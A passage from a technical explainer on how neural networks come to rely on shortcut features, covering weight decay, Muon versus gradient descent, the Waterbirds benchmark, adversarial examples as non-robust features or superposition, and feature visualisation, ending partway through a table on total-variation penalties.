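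Weight decay could cause this drop because the sum of the squared weights in a matrix equals the sum of its squared singular values. The penalty shrinks every pattern, but the training loss restores those that matter, so mainly the unimportant ones disappear. The thesis reports the same effect in larger networks for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. More weight decay produced lower ranks. Moderate amounts could improve results on held-out data, but too much made the weights collapse.

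These measurements are compatible with the circuit-efficiency explanation but do not test it, because they do not separate the two circuits or show how efficient each one is. Weight decay is also not always necessary, since generalisation coincided with a fall in rank even without it when the training data included 90 per cent of the examples.

In grokking, as in the example with x₁ and x₂, the penalty favours the solution that needs less weight. This helps with modular addition because memorising many separate sums takes more weight than implementing the rule that generates them. But a spurious feature that predicts most labels can also need little weight, and the penalty then does harm by favouring it.

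### Learning features one by one or together

The optimiser can change which features a network relies on even without a penalty. In simple linear networks, gradient descent learns one pattern at a time, while the simplified Muon described earlier learns them together. *To Use or not to Use Muon* also compares how long each pattern takes. With gradient descent, the time to learn a pattern is proportional to 1/s, where s is its strength in the data, so a pattern with a hundredth of the strength takes 100 times as long. With the simplified Muon, all patterns grow at the same rate until they are complete, so the time is proportional to √s and the weaker pattern takes a tenth as long as the stronger one.

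To see how this affects shortcuts, the researchers added one bright pixel to every MNIST training image. Its position depended on the digit, so a network could learn to recognise either the digit or the pixel's position. They trained small convolutional networks with Muon and with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. They tested the networks on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel was in the position for a different digit.

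The network trained with gradient descent relied only on the digit for much longer. At the end of training, it followed the digit more often when the pixel and the digit disagreed, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Both networks had learned both features, since a simple classifier trained on their last hidden layer could recover either one. The optimiser had changed how much each feature influenced the output.

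Gradient descent was more accurate than Muon on images without the pixel when the training pixel was faint, but Muon was more accurate when it was bright. A faint pixel is a weaker pattern than the digit, so gradient descent learns the digit first. A bright pixel is a stronger pattern than the digit, so gradient descent favours it, while Muon learns both together. The same reversal appeared when only 90 or 95 per cent of the training images contained the pixel.

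Neither optimiser is therefore better at avoiding spurious features in general. The results also complicate the usual account of simplicity bias. A single pixel is a very simple feature, but gradient descent did not learn it first when it was faint. The comparison between optimisers uses each network from the point in training when it performed best on images without the pixel. A developer who did not know about the shortcut would have no such images and could not tell when to stop training.

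Learning patterns separately can also prevent a network from finding what they have in common. In another experiment, small transformers learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The transformer trained with gradient descent could then count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but the one trained with Muon could not. The researchers suggest that Muon spread the related rules across separate attention heads, while gradient descent reused the same structure.

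This advantage disappeared with a different loss function, with layer normalisation, or with the fully connected layers that normally accompany attention. In each case, gradient descent also failed to learn the missing step. Large language models use all three, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether Muon harms generalisation in them.

### Waterbirds

In the examples so far, regularisation has no information about which features are reliable. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested whether regularisation can still reduce reliance on a shortcut. They created Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most birds appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

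The researchers divided the images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. A network that relies on the background can have high average accuracy but will do badly on the groups where the background is misleading. They therefore measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the network classifies worst. After ordinary training, a standard network classified 97.3 per cent of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0 per cent in its worst group.

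They compared ordinary training with group-robust training, which minimises the highest group loss rather than the average loss. They also tried early stopping and a weight penalty 10,000 times the usual strength. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

| Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group-robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
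| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

In ordinary training, regularisation made the network rely much more on the shortcut. A strongly regularised network cannot fit every training example, and it can misclassify a small group with little increase in its average loss. With the strong penalty, the network correctly classified only 35.7 per cent of its worst group even on the training data, though its average test accuracy was still 95.7 per cent.

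Group-robust training needs the regularisation for a different reason. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so there is little left to reduce in the worst group. The network may have memorised the few waterbirds on land without learning what distinguishes them from landbirds. Once regularisation prevents memorisation, the network can do well on the small groups only by learning features that also work on new images.

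On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where hair colour correlates with gender, group-robust training and ordinary training both reached 41.1 per cent accuracy in the worst group with standard regularisation. With the strong penalty, group-robust training reached 86.7 per cent. The penalty did not help BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, but early stopping did. All these results depended on group labels for every training example, so the developers had to know what the shortcut was.

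Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, varied the size of the model instead. They used group labels to give each group the same total weight in the loss. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 random features had a worst-group error of 26.6 per cent. Larger models that made no training errors had worst-group errors of at least 42.4 per cent, although their average error was lower.

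Large models tend to learn the solution that requires them to memorise the fewest examples. Suppose that the background is misleading in 100 of 1,000 images, while the bird is too unclear to identify in 200. A model has to memorise 100 images if it uses the background and 200 if it uses the bird, so it will tend to use the background. Giving the 100 images more weight does not help a model that already fits them all.

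In simulations, larger models did worse on the smallest groups only when the groups were sufficiently unequal in size and the spurious feature was clear enough relative to the reliable one. Discarding examples from the large groups until all the groups were the same size worked better than reweighting the examples. A large model trained on a balanced subset of less than 5 per cent of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it. This suggests that the composition of the data can matter more than the amount, but this method, too, requires group labels.

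### Reducing reliance with fewer labels

Last-layer retraining needs group labels for far fewer images. Developers first train a network in the ordinary way, then keep its features fixed and retrain only the final layer, which combines them into an answer, on a smaller set of images with balanced groups. This can work because a network that relies on backgrounds may still have learned to recognise birds, much as the networks in the pixel experiment had learned both features.

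Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, tried to avoid group labels altogether. They begin with a condition for when a network learns the spurious feature first:

βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀

Here βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the spurious and reliable features, and α is the fraction of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. If α is 0.95, 2α − 1 is 0.9, so the spurious feature needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the reliable one. If α is 0.6, it has to be more than five times as strong, because the examples where it disagrees with the label cancel most of those where it agrees.

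When the condition holds, the network's loss on an example early in training is lower than random guessing would give if the example fits the shortcut, and higher if it doesn't, however clear the bird is. The proof covers only a simplified data model and networks whose kernel stays nearly constant. In practice, common ways of selecting difficult examples therefore fail to distinguish a bird on an unusual background from one that is hard to recognise.

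The method therefore measures the two kinds of difficulty separately. It trains a first network that gives extra weight to examples that are already easy for it, which strengthens its reliance on the shortcut. A second network then trains with the first one's predictions added to its own, so it mainly has to learn what the shortcut doesn't explain. Each network's loss on an example, averaged over training, is one of the two scores. The method first selects examples that the shortcut doesn't explain, then fills the remaining places according to how difficult the reliable feature is. A new network then trains normally on the selected tenth of the data.

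The table shows the results on Waterbirds that Fazla and Hashemi report, along with the group labels each method needs.

| Method | Group labels needed | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with balanced classes | None | 81.2% | 98.0% |
| Group-robust training | Training and validation images | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation images only | 92.1% | 96.7% |
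| Memorisation-guided selection | None | 91.9% | 92.8% |

The new method does about as well as the two that use group labels, though its average accuracy is lower than last-layer retraining's. The figures for group-robust and last-layer training come from earlier papers, so differences of a point or so mean little. Ordinary training also did much better here than in the 2019 experiment, which makes comparisons between studies unreliable. Using a random tenth of the data gave a worst-group accuracy of only 62.2 per cent, so the gain came from the choice of examples.

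The advantage was larger on some other datasets. On UrbanCars-B, worst-group accuracy was 84.3 per cent with memorisation-guided selection and 77.5 per cent with last-layer retraining. On a version of MNIST where colour matched the label in 99.5 per cent of examples, memorisation-guided selection raised worst-group accuracy from 56.6 to 83.4 per cent.

Without group labels, the method relies on the spurious feature being the easiest for the network to learn. This is true of the backgrounds in Waterbirds, but gradient descent learned the digit, which was the reliable feature, before the faint pixel. On such data, the method could treat the reliable feature as the shortcut and select examples that discourage the network from using it.

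A second approach that needs no group labels blocks the features a network has already learned. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* tests it on the joined MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, where ordinary networks ignore the photographs. The method trains a small four-layer network and records the input directions of the three strongest patterns in each weight matrix. It then trains a new network from scratch while removing those directions from both the weights and their updates. Each further round adds more directions to remove.

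The first networks relied on the digits as usual. In later rounds, swapping the photographs for ones from the other class raised the error above 60 per cent, so the networks had begun to use the photographs. Muon alone did not have this effect, even though it strengthens weaker patterns. Perhaps the digits were so much easier to learn that using them removed the error before the photographs could contribute, but the experiment does not test this.

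Blocking directions forces a network to find other features, whether or not they are better. Error on ordinary test images rose in later rounds because the photographs were harder to classify than the digits. Choosing which round's network to use still requires some knowledge of which features are reliable. The method also failed on larger image classifiers, where combining networks from different rounds worked no better than combining independently trained ones.

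## Adversarial examples as predictive patterns that people do not see

Image classifiers use some patterns that are too faint for people to see. Many of these patterns predict the labels of new images, but a slight change to an image can reverse them, which is one cause of adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples makes networks rely more on features that look natural to people, but it also makes them less accurate on ordinary images.

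### How tiny changes add up

An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change to an image x that raises the network's loss as much as possible. The weights stay fixed, and y is the correct label:

maximise loss(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the altered image inside a small ball around the original. Researchers measure the size of the change, ‖δ‖, as either the largest change to any pixel value or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The standard search method, projected gradient descent, changes the pixels step by step in the direction that raises the loss. If a step takes the image outside the ball, the method moves it back to the ball's edge.

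A linear model shows how invisible changes can have a large effect. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. The first input equals y in 90 per cent of examples and −y in the rest. Each of 10,000 other inputs equals 0.02y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of any one of these faint inputs matches the label only 50.8 per cent of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the sign of the average matches the label 97.7 per cent of the time.

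Suppose an adversary can change every input by up to 0.04, a twenty-fifth of the noise in each faint input. If all the changes point towards the wrong class, the average shifts by 0.04 and its sign is right only 2.3 per cent of the time. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically shifting the average by 0.0004. The first input keeps its sign in both cases. In general, an adversary who can change each input by up to ε can lower the output of a linear model with weights wᵢ by ε Σ|wᵢ|. With many inputs, this can be large even if each weight is small.

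Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each image. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that less linear networks are not more robust, so near-linearity cannot be the whole explanation. They propose that networks give weight to faint patterns because those patterns help to predict the label.

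### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f(x) that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an adversary has changed each input to make y·f(x) as low as possible:

average of [lowest y·f(x + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε] > 0

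In the linear example, the first input has a usefulness of 0.80, and the average of the faint inputs, once rescaled, has a usefulness of 0.89. Under attack, these fall to 0.76 and −0.89, so the average is a useful but non-robust feature. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so it does not favour the first input.

A non-robust feature can predict labels in a new collection of photographs and fail only when someone deliberately reverses it, so it is not necessarily spurious in the way that a background is.

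### Training on labels that look wrong

To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10. The first was meant to keep only robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until it produced nearly the same activations as the training image in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They then gave the changed image the training image's label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network.

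They then trained new networks and tested them on normal CIFAR-10 images, with and without perturbations. The table gives accuracy for two limits on perturbation size, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to pixel values. At the larger limit, a perturbation spread evenly over the image would change each pixel value by about 2 on a scale of 255.

| Training images | Training method | No perturbation | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
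|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Matched to robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Matched to ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the first new dataset, without adversarial examples, produced a fairly robust network. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on which features the training data contain.

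The other new datasets tested whether non-robust features are enough for classification. The researchers perturbed each image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the images looked unchanged and the labels looked wrong. In one version, the researchers chose the wrong class at random. In the other, they used the class after the correct one in the list, so every picture of one kind of object had the same wrong label.

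Networks trained on these images still classified normal, correctly labelled test images far better than chance, which is 10 per cent. They reached 63.3 per cent with random relabelling and 43.7 per cent with fixed relabelling. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9 and 64.4 per cent.

The version that shifts every label by a fixed rule is the stronger test. A network that learned from what people can see would have given every test image the next class in the list, and would have been wrong each time. The trained network gave the next class for only 16.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network instead, 65.5 per cent of answers followed the shifted labels and only 5.8 per cent were correct. The useful information must therefore have come from the ordinary network's perturbations.

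These hidden patterns were also predictive on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of similar photographs. The networks reached 44 per cent accuracy on it when trained with fixed relabelling and 55 per cent when trained with random relabelling.

The experiment also suggests why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a perturbation made for one network fools another. If two networks have learned the same non-robust features, a perturbation that reverses those features should affect both. Among five architectures, those that learned more from the fixed relabelling were easier to fool with perturbations made for the original network.

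### Some adversarial examples are bugs

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies to this work published in the journal Distill, Goh (2019) showed that robust features explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy obtained with random relabelling. A perturbation towards "dog" can make an image very slightly more dog-like, in ways a person could recognise if the changes were stronger. A model can learn from this faint resemblance when labels are random, because the features of the original image are not consistently associated with a different label. Fixed relabelling avoids the problem because the visible features consistently indicate a different class.

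In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unperturbed images that were all mislabelled, and it also generalised to the normal test set. Wallace therefore regards the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original researchers reply that such errors also pass on useful features. If a model calls a horse on grass a frog because the picture is green, a second model trained on that answer can learn to associate green with frogs.

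The most direct challenge came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran searched for perturbations that made one network output a chosen wrong label while ten others, trained from different random starts, still output the right one. These perturbations worked on the first network 98.6 per cent of the time, but produced the same wrong label in a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time. Standard perturbations of the same maximum size did so 52.1 per cent of the time.

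Nakkiran then repeated the fixed relabelling experiment with these perturbations. The new network classified only 2.5 per cent of normal test images correctly and followed the shifted labels 75.9 per cent of the time, so it had learned from the visible features. These adversarial examples contained no hidden pattern that was useful for classification. Even with standard perturbations, the network followed the shifted labels (40.4 per cent) more often than the correct ones (23.7 per cent). How much a network prefers non-robust features therefore depends on the details of the experiment.

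Adversarial examples can also arise when the data have no faint predictive patterns. Nakkiran made a dataset of all-black and all-white images, added a little noise to the pixels and gave 10 per cent of the images the wrong label. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But a network that had fitted 99.9 per cent of its 10,000 training images changed its classification of almost every test image after a change of 0.01. To fit the wrong labels, it had learned a function that changed sharply between similar images. Early stopping, after one pass through the data, produced a robust network.

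Engstrom and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can be bugs, and said they had never meant to attribute them entirely to the dataset. They maintained that fixing such bugs would not be enough, because standard attacks also exploit features that generalise. They pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer between networks and that a new network learned nothing from them, which fits their explanation of transfer.

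The definition of a non-robust feature remains a weak point. Nakkiran argues that every dataset has such features under the original definition, because a robust feature becomes non-robust if one adds a term that an adversary can change but that has no effect on natural images. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, but note that a feature of this kind could not have produced their relabelling results. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both non-robust features and "adversarial bugs" as categories, and uses the second term only for blind spots of a particular set of weights.

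### Faint patterns and image frequency

Some of the patterns that people do not see are in the high frequencies of an image. Networks can classify by these patterns, but the patterns are more useful in some settings than in others. Wang and colleagues trained networks on either the low or the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 images and tested them on complete images. Networks trained on low frequencies reached between 62 and 77 per cent accuracy, depending on where the researchers divided the spectrum. Those trained on high frequencies reached only 9 to 20 per cent, although they had fitted at least 93 per cent of their training images.

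Yin and colleagues had much more success with high frequencies on ImageNet, but they filtered the test images as well as the training images. High-frequency patterns can therefore predict the label, but a network that has learned only those patterns may fail on images that also contain low frequencies.

Adversarial training seems to reduce the use of high frequencies. Wang and colleagues found that it produces smoother filters in a network's first layer, meaning that neighbouring weights are more alike. Such filters respond less to fine patterns. To test whether smoothness alone makes a network robust, they smoothed the filters of an ordinary network after training. Accuracy under a standard attack rose from 0.3 to only 8.6 per cent, while accuracy on normal images fell from 85.6 to 63.1 per cent. The adversarially trained network reached 40.3 per cent under attack and 70.7 per cent on normal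 images, so most of its robustness must have come from something other than smooth filters.

Yin and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training and with noise augmentation, which adds random noise to the training images. They added waves of different frequencies to test images and measured the errors. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Both other methods made the network much more robust to high frequencies but less robust to the lowest ones. When the noise added to test images contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two.

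This helps to explain why both methods make networks better at classifying noisy images and many blurred ones, but worse with fog or altered contrast, which mainly change low frequencies. In one earlier test that Yin and colleagues cite, adversarial training reduced accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent, so training for robustness to small perturbations can make a network less robust to other changes.

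However, frequency does not fully explain robustness. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise that had the same frequency spectrum as fog. It became more robust to low-frequency waves but worse at recognising images in fog. In the heaviest fog, its accuracy was 46.3 per cent, compared with 74.3 per cent for the ordinary network. Training on a varied set of image alterations improved robustness to nearly all the kinds of corruption they tested.

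### Adversarial training as a regulariser

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss on each training example with the highest loss an adversary can cause:

minimise the average of [highest loss(x + δ, y) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

For a linear classifier, this has the same effect as subtracting ε Σ|wᵢ| from the score for the correct answer. Adversarial training is therefore a form of regularisation, but it can favour different features than weight decay does. In the earlier example, a model could use only the first input, with a weight of 1, or only the 10,000 faint inputs, with a weight of 0.005 each. Both give outputs of about the same size. The sum of squared weights is 1 for the first input and 0.25 for the faint ones, so weight decay favours the faint inputs. But an adversary that can change each input by up to 0.04 can lower the score by 0.04 in the first case and 2 in the second, so adversarial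 training favours the first input.

Ilyas and colleagues describe the preference for natural features as a prior over features. They analyse two classes whose examples form clouds around different centres. A classifier's gradient shows how each input would have to change to raise the score of a class, and they prove that adversarial training can align this gradient more closely with the line between the centres.

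Suppose two classes are centred at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the variances of the two inputs are 1 and 0.01. The best ordinary classifier divides each coordinate of the first centre by the variance of that input, which gives the weights (1, 10). Its gradient points mainly along the second input, even though the classes are much further apart along the first. Adversarial training acts roughly as if every input had extra variance. Adding 1 to both variances gives weights of about (0.5, 0.1), so the gradient now points mainly along the first input, as does the line between the two centres.

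In image classifiers, this would make the gradient look less like noise and more like a recognisable change of object. Earlier studies found that gradients in adversarially trained networks do look more meaningful to people. Since feature visualisation follows such gradients, non-robust features may explain some of the noise in unconstrained pictures. Ilyas and colleagues warn that making an ordinary network's explanations look natural can hide features that the network uses. Adversarial training partly avoids this conflict, but the resulting pictures describe a different network.

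A network with natural-looking gradients can still classify images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two of the classifiers to favour different classes, and asked 60 people to choose between those classes. On the pictures generated to make it disagree with another classifier, each classifier matched individual people's answers 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time. The majority answer of the other participants matched an individual's answer at least 85 per cent of the time.

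The average in this test had to be near 50 per cent, because whenever two networks disagree, a person choosing between their answers must agree with exactly one. The four networks could still have differed from each other, but none did clearly better than the rest. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks, which had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. However, in an earlier experiment with small images, people mostly agreed with an adversarially trained network when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

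### What robustness costs

Robustness is hard to measure because a weak attack can make a network look safer than it is. AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, reduces this problem. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that robustness measured with AutoAttack was lower than originally reported for 48 of 49 defences, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

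*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models published between 2018 and 2024 with models trained in the ordinary way. The table gives average accuracy on normal images and under AutoAttack. The last column shows how far accuracy on normal images falls below that of an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture.

| Dataset | Largest change to a pixel value | Normal images | Under attack | Accuracy cost |
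|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model reached 93.6 per cent accuracy on normal images and 75.3 per cent under attack, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5 per cent on normal images. Bunzel could match only about half of the 186 models to an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture. For the matched models on CIFAR-100, the average loss of accuracy was 14.0 points instead of 17.5.

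The linear example shows why making a model robust may reduce its accuracy. A model that uses only the first input is right 90 per cent of the time, with or without an attack, while one that uses the faint inputs is right 97.7 per cent of the time until someone attacks it. But this trade-off does not exist on every dataset. Ilyas and colleagues describe one on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate one that is not robust.

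### Interference between features

The non-robust-feature account looks for vulnerability in the patterns that the data contain. Another explanation looks at how the network stores its features. According to the superposition hypothesis, which is itself disputed, a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the network's reading of feature j is

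aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum covers all the other features. Suppose that feature j has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 others. If a natural image fully activates three of them, they add 0.3 to the reading. If an adversary activates all 100 at a strength of only 0.1, they add 1, as much as if feature j were fully present. This is the same accumulation of small changes as in the linear example, but it takes place among the network's features instead of its inputs.

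*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) studied small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When fewer features were active at a time, the networks packed more of them into the same space and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced this packing. Networks that arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions were less vulnerable than the overall trend would suggest, so the pattern of overlaps matters as well as their number.

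Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18 image classifiers, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained classifiers more accurately than those of ordinary ones, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the ordinary classifier, a strong attack raised the average number of active entries from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks activate many overlapping features at once.

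*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses an artificial task in which each input counts as evidence for one class and the right answer is the class with the largest total. The researchers could therefore check whether a perturbation had changed the right answer or only the network's answer. When the network had fewer hidden dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features. When it had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

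The task also suggests that attacks may transfer because networks arrange their features in similar ways. Networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently when the inputs were independent, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When correlations among the inputs pushed the networks towards the same arrangement, 98 per cent transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer before the final layer of vision transformers trained to classify images. They used the overlaps between classes in the final layer to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that turned "truck" into "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.89 when the ten classes of CIFAR-10 were compressed into two dimensions, but only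 0.16 with ten dimensions. Overlaps in the final layer therefore explain little about attacks when there are enough dimensions for every class. Overlaps in earlier layers might still matter, but the main experiments did not measure them.

Weight decay had a similar effect to the narrow layer. As its strength increased from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Strong weight decay may therefore increase this kind of vulnerability, although the correlation measures the pattern of an attack's effects, not how easily it succeeds.

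### Telling the two explanations apart

Either mechanism can make a model vulnerable without the other. The linear model with 10,000 faint inputs is vulnerable without superposition, since it has only one output and stores no overlapping features. The network in the artificial task is vulnerable even though its data contain only direct evidence for each class and no hidden patterns. It is still unclear how much each mechanism contributes in real image classifiers.

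Much of the evidence fits both explanations. Transfer could result from shared non-robust features or from similar arrangements of overlapping features. Gorton and Lewis interpret the relabelling experiment as evidence that perturbations contain mixtures of useful features that interfere with one another. Their finding about adversarially trained classifiers is also ambiguous. If adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store, so superposition should decrease even if it did not cause the vulnerability.

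The explanations differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the pattern itself and the changes the adversary may make. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust if its direction is separate from those that affect the decision, and fragile if it overlaps with them. A decisive experiment would therefore give the network more dimensions in which to represent its features, while keeping the features and the data the same. The network should become much more robust if superposition is the main cause, but remain vulnerable if non-robust features are, because the faint patterns would still influence its answers. Stevinson and colleagues could do something close to this in their artificial task. But widening a real classifier may also change which features it learns, and Gorton and Lewis had no method for changing superposition alone.

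## Searching for the input that excites a unit, with and without constraints

Without constraints, feature visualisation usually produces fine patterns that look like noise to people. Researchers therefore add constraints that favour smoother images or patterns that still excite the unit when the image is moved slightly. These constraints work well on older image classifiers but less well on newer ones, and they can remove patterns that the network uses.

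### Following the gradient

One way to find out what a unit responds to is to look for the photographs that excite it most. But things that appear together in photographs are hard to tell apart, such as a dog's eyes and its fur. Activation maximisation, a method from 2009, instead builds an image from scratch. It starts from random noise and repeats the step

new x = x + η ∂a(x)/∂x

where x is the image, a(x) is the unit's activation and η is the step size. The gradient ∂a(x)/∂x has one entry per pixel, which gives how fast the activation rises as that pixel gets brighter.

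The target can be a single neuron, a channel (one feature measured at every position in the image) or a class. For a class, the search can maximise either the score or the probability, which also rises when the scores of other classes fall. If two classes have scores of 5 and 3, the first has a probability of 88 per cent. Lowering the second score to −3 raises this to 99.97 per cent, although the image contains no more evidence for the first class. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, maximise the score for this reason. *Feature Visualization* also reports better pictures from maximising scores, but suggests this may be because probabilities are harder to optimise.

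### What an unconstrained search finds

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes the results of unconstrained searches as collections of "hacks", such as extreme pixel values, regular high-frequency patterns, and copies of common motifs without overall structure.

Activation maximisation follows the same kind of gradient as a search for an adversarial example, but it doesn't have to stay close to an original image. In the earlier linear model with 10,000 faint inputs, changing each input by 0.04 was enough to mislead it. A search without a limit could change each input by 1, which would move their average 25 times as far.

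Non-robust features may therefore account for some of the noise, which would explain why adversarially trained networks need less constraint. But some of the noise comes from how the gradient passes through the network.

### Checkerboards in the gradient

Many convolutional networks shrink the image with strided convolution, in which a filter moves more than one pixel at a time. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, explain how this produces a pattern in the gradient. For example, a filter that is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time along a row covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each contribute to two outputs, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 contribute to only one. If all the filter's weights are 1 and every output matters equally, the gradient for pixels 2 to 6 is 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. In two dimensions, the unevenness multiplies,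 so some pixels receive four times the gradient of others.

The pattern can appear even if the filter's positions do not overlap. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 16 × 16 image in which every pixel is 1. The filter covers two pixels by two, has the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, and moves two pixels at a time, so each pixel is multiplied by only one weight. When the search maximises the sum of the outputs, the gradient is −1 for one pixel in each block of four and 1 for the other three. Following this gradient would turn a uniform image into a regular grid of dark dots.

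Max pooling, another way of shrinking an image, keeps only the largest value in each small region, so the gradient reaches only the position that had this value. Odena and colleagues believe this causes a second, less regular kind of high-frequency pattern.

One remedy is to average the gradient over several positions of the filter. Herdt and colleagues use four positions, shifting the filter by zero or one pixel in each direction. In their example, every pixel then receives (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and the grid disappears. They also trained replacement layers that shrink the image by interpolation. ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.15 to 76.05 per cent. Across all the networks they tested, the roughness of the gradient in hidden layers fell by an average of 31.5 per cent. Much of the roughness remained, so strided convolution is probably only part of the cause.

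Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest another cause. In the first layer of a convolutional network, some filters detect slow (low-frequency) changes in brightness across the image and others detect fast (high-frequency) ones. Photographs contain more low-frequency variation, and the five lowest-frequency edge filters had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five highest-frequency ones. For both groups to influence the next layer equally, the weights on the high-frequency filters would have to be about 17 times as large. But larger weights pass back larger gradients, so the search would change fine patterns more than coarse ones.

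If the network's layers add noise to the gradient, units near the input should be easier to visualise. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) got clear pictures of colours and geometric patterns from early-layer units in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, without the full set of constraints that later layers needed. However, early units also respond to simpler patterns, and that alone may explain why they are easier to visualise.

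### Penalising rough images

The most direct way to discourage noise is to subtract a penalty from the activation, as in the earlier example with squared pixel values:

a(x) − λR(x)

where λ is again the strength of the penalty and R(x) measures how unnatural an image is. Nobody has an exact formula for naturalness, so researchers use simpler properties, such as smoothness. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For a row of pixels, it is

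R(x) = Σ |xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ|

The table compares three rows of four pixels, with invented activations. The last three columns give the objective for different values of λ.

| Row | Total variation | Activation | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating: 0, 3, 0, 3 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 1 | −8 |
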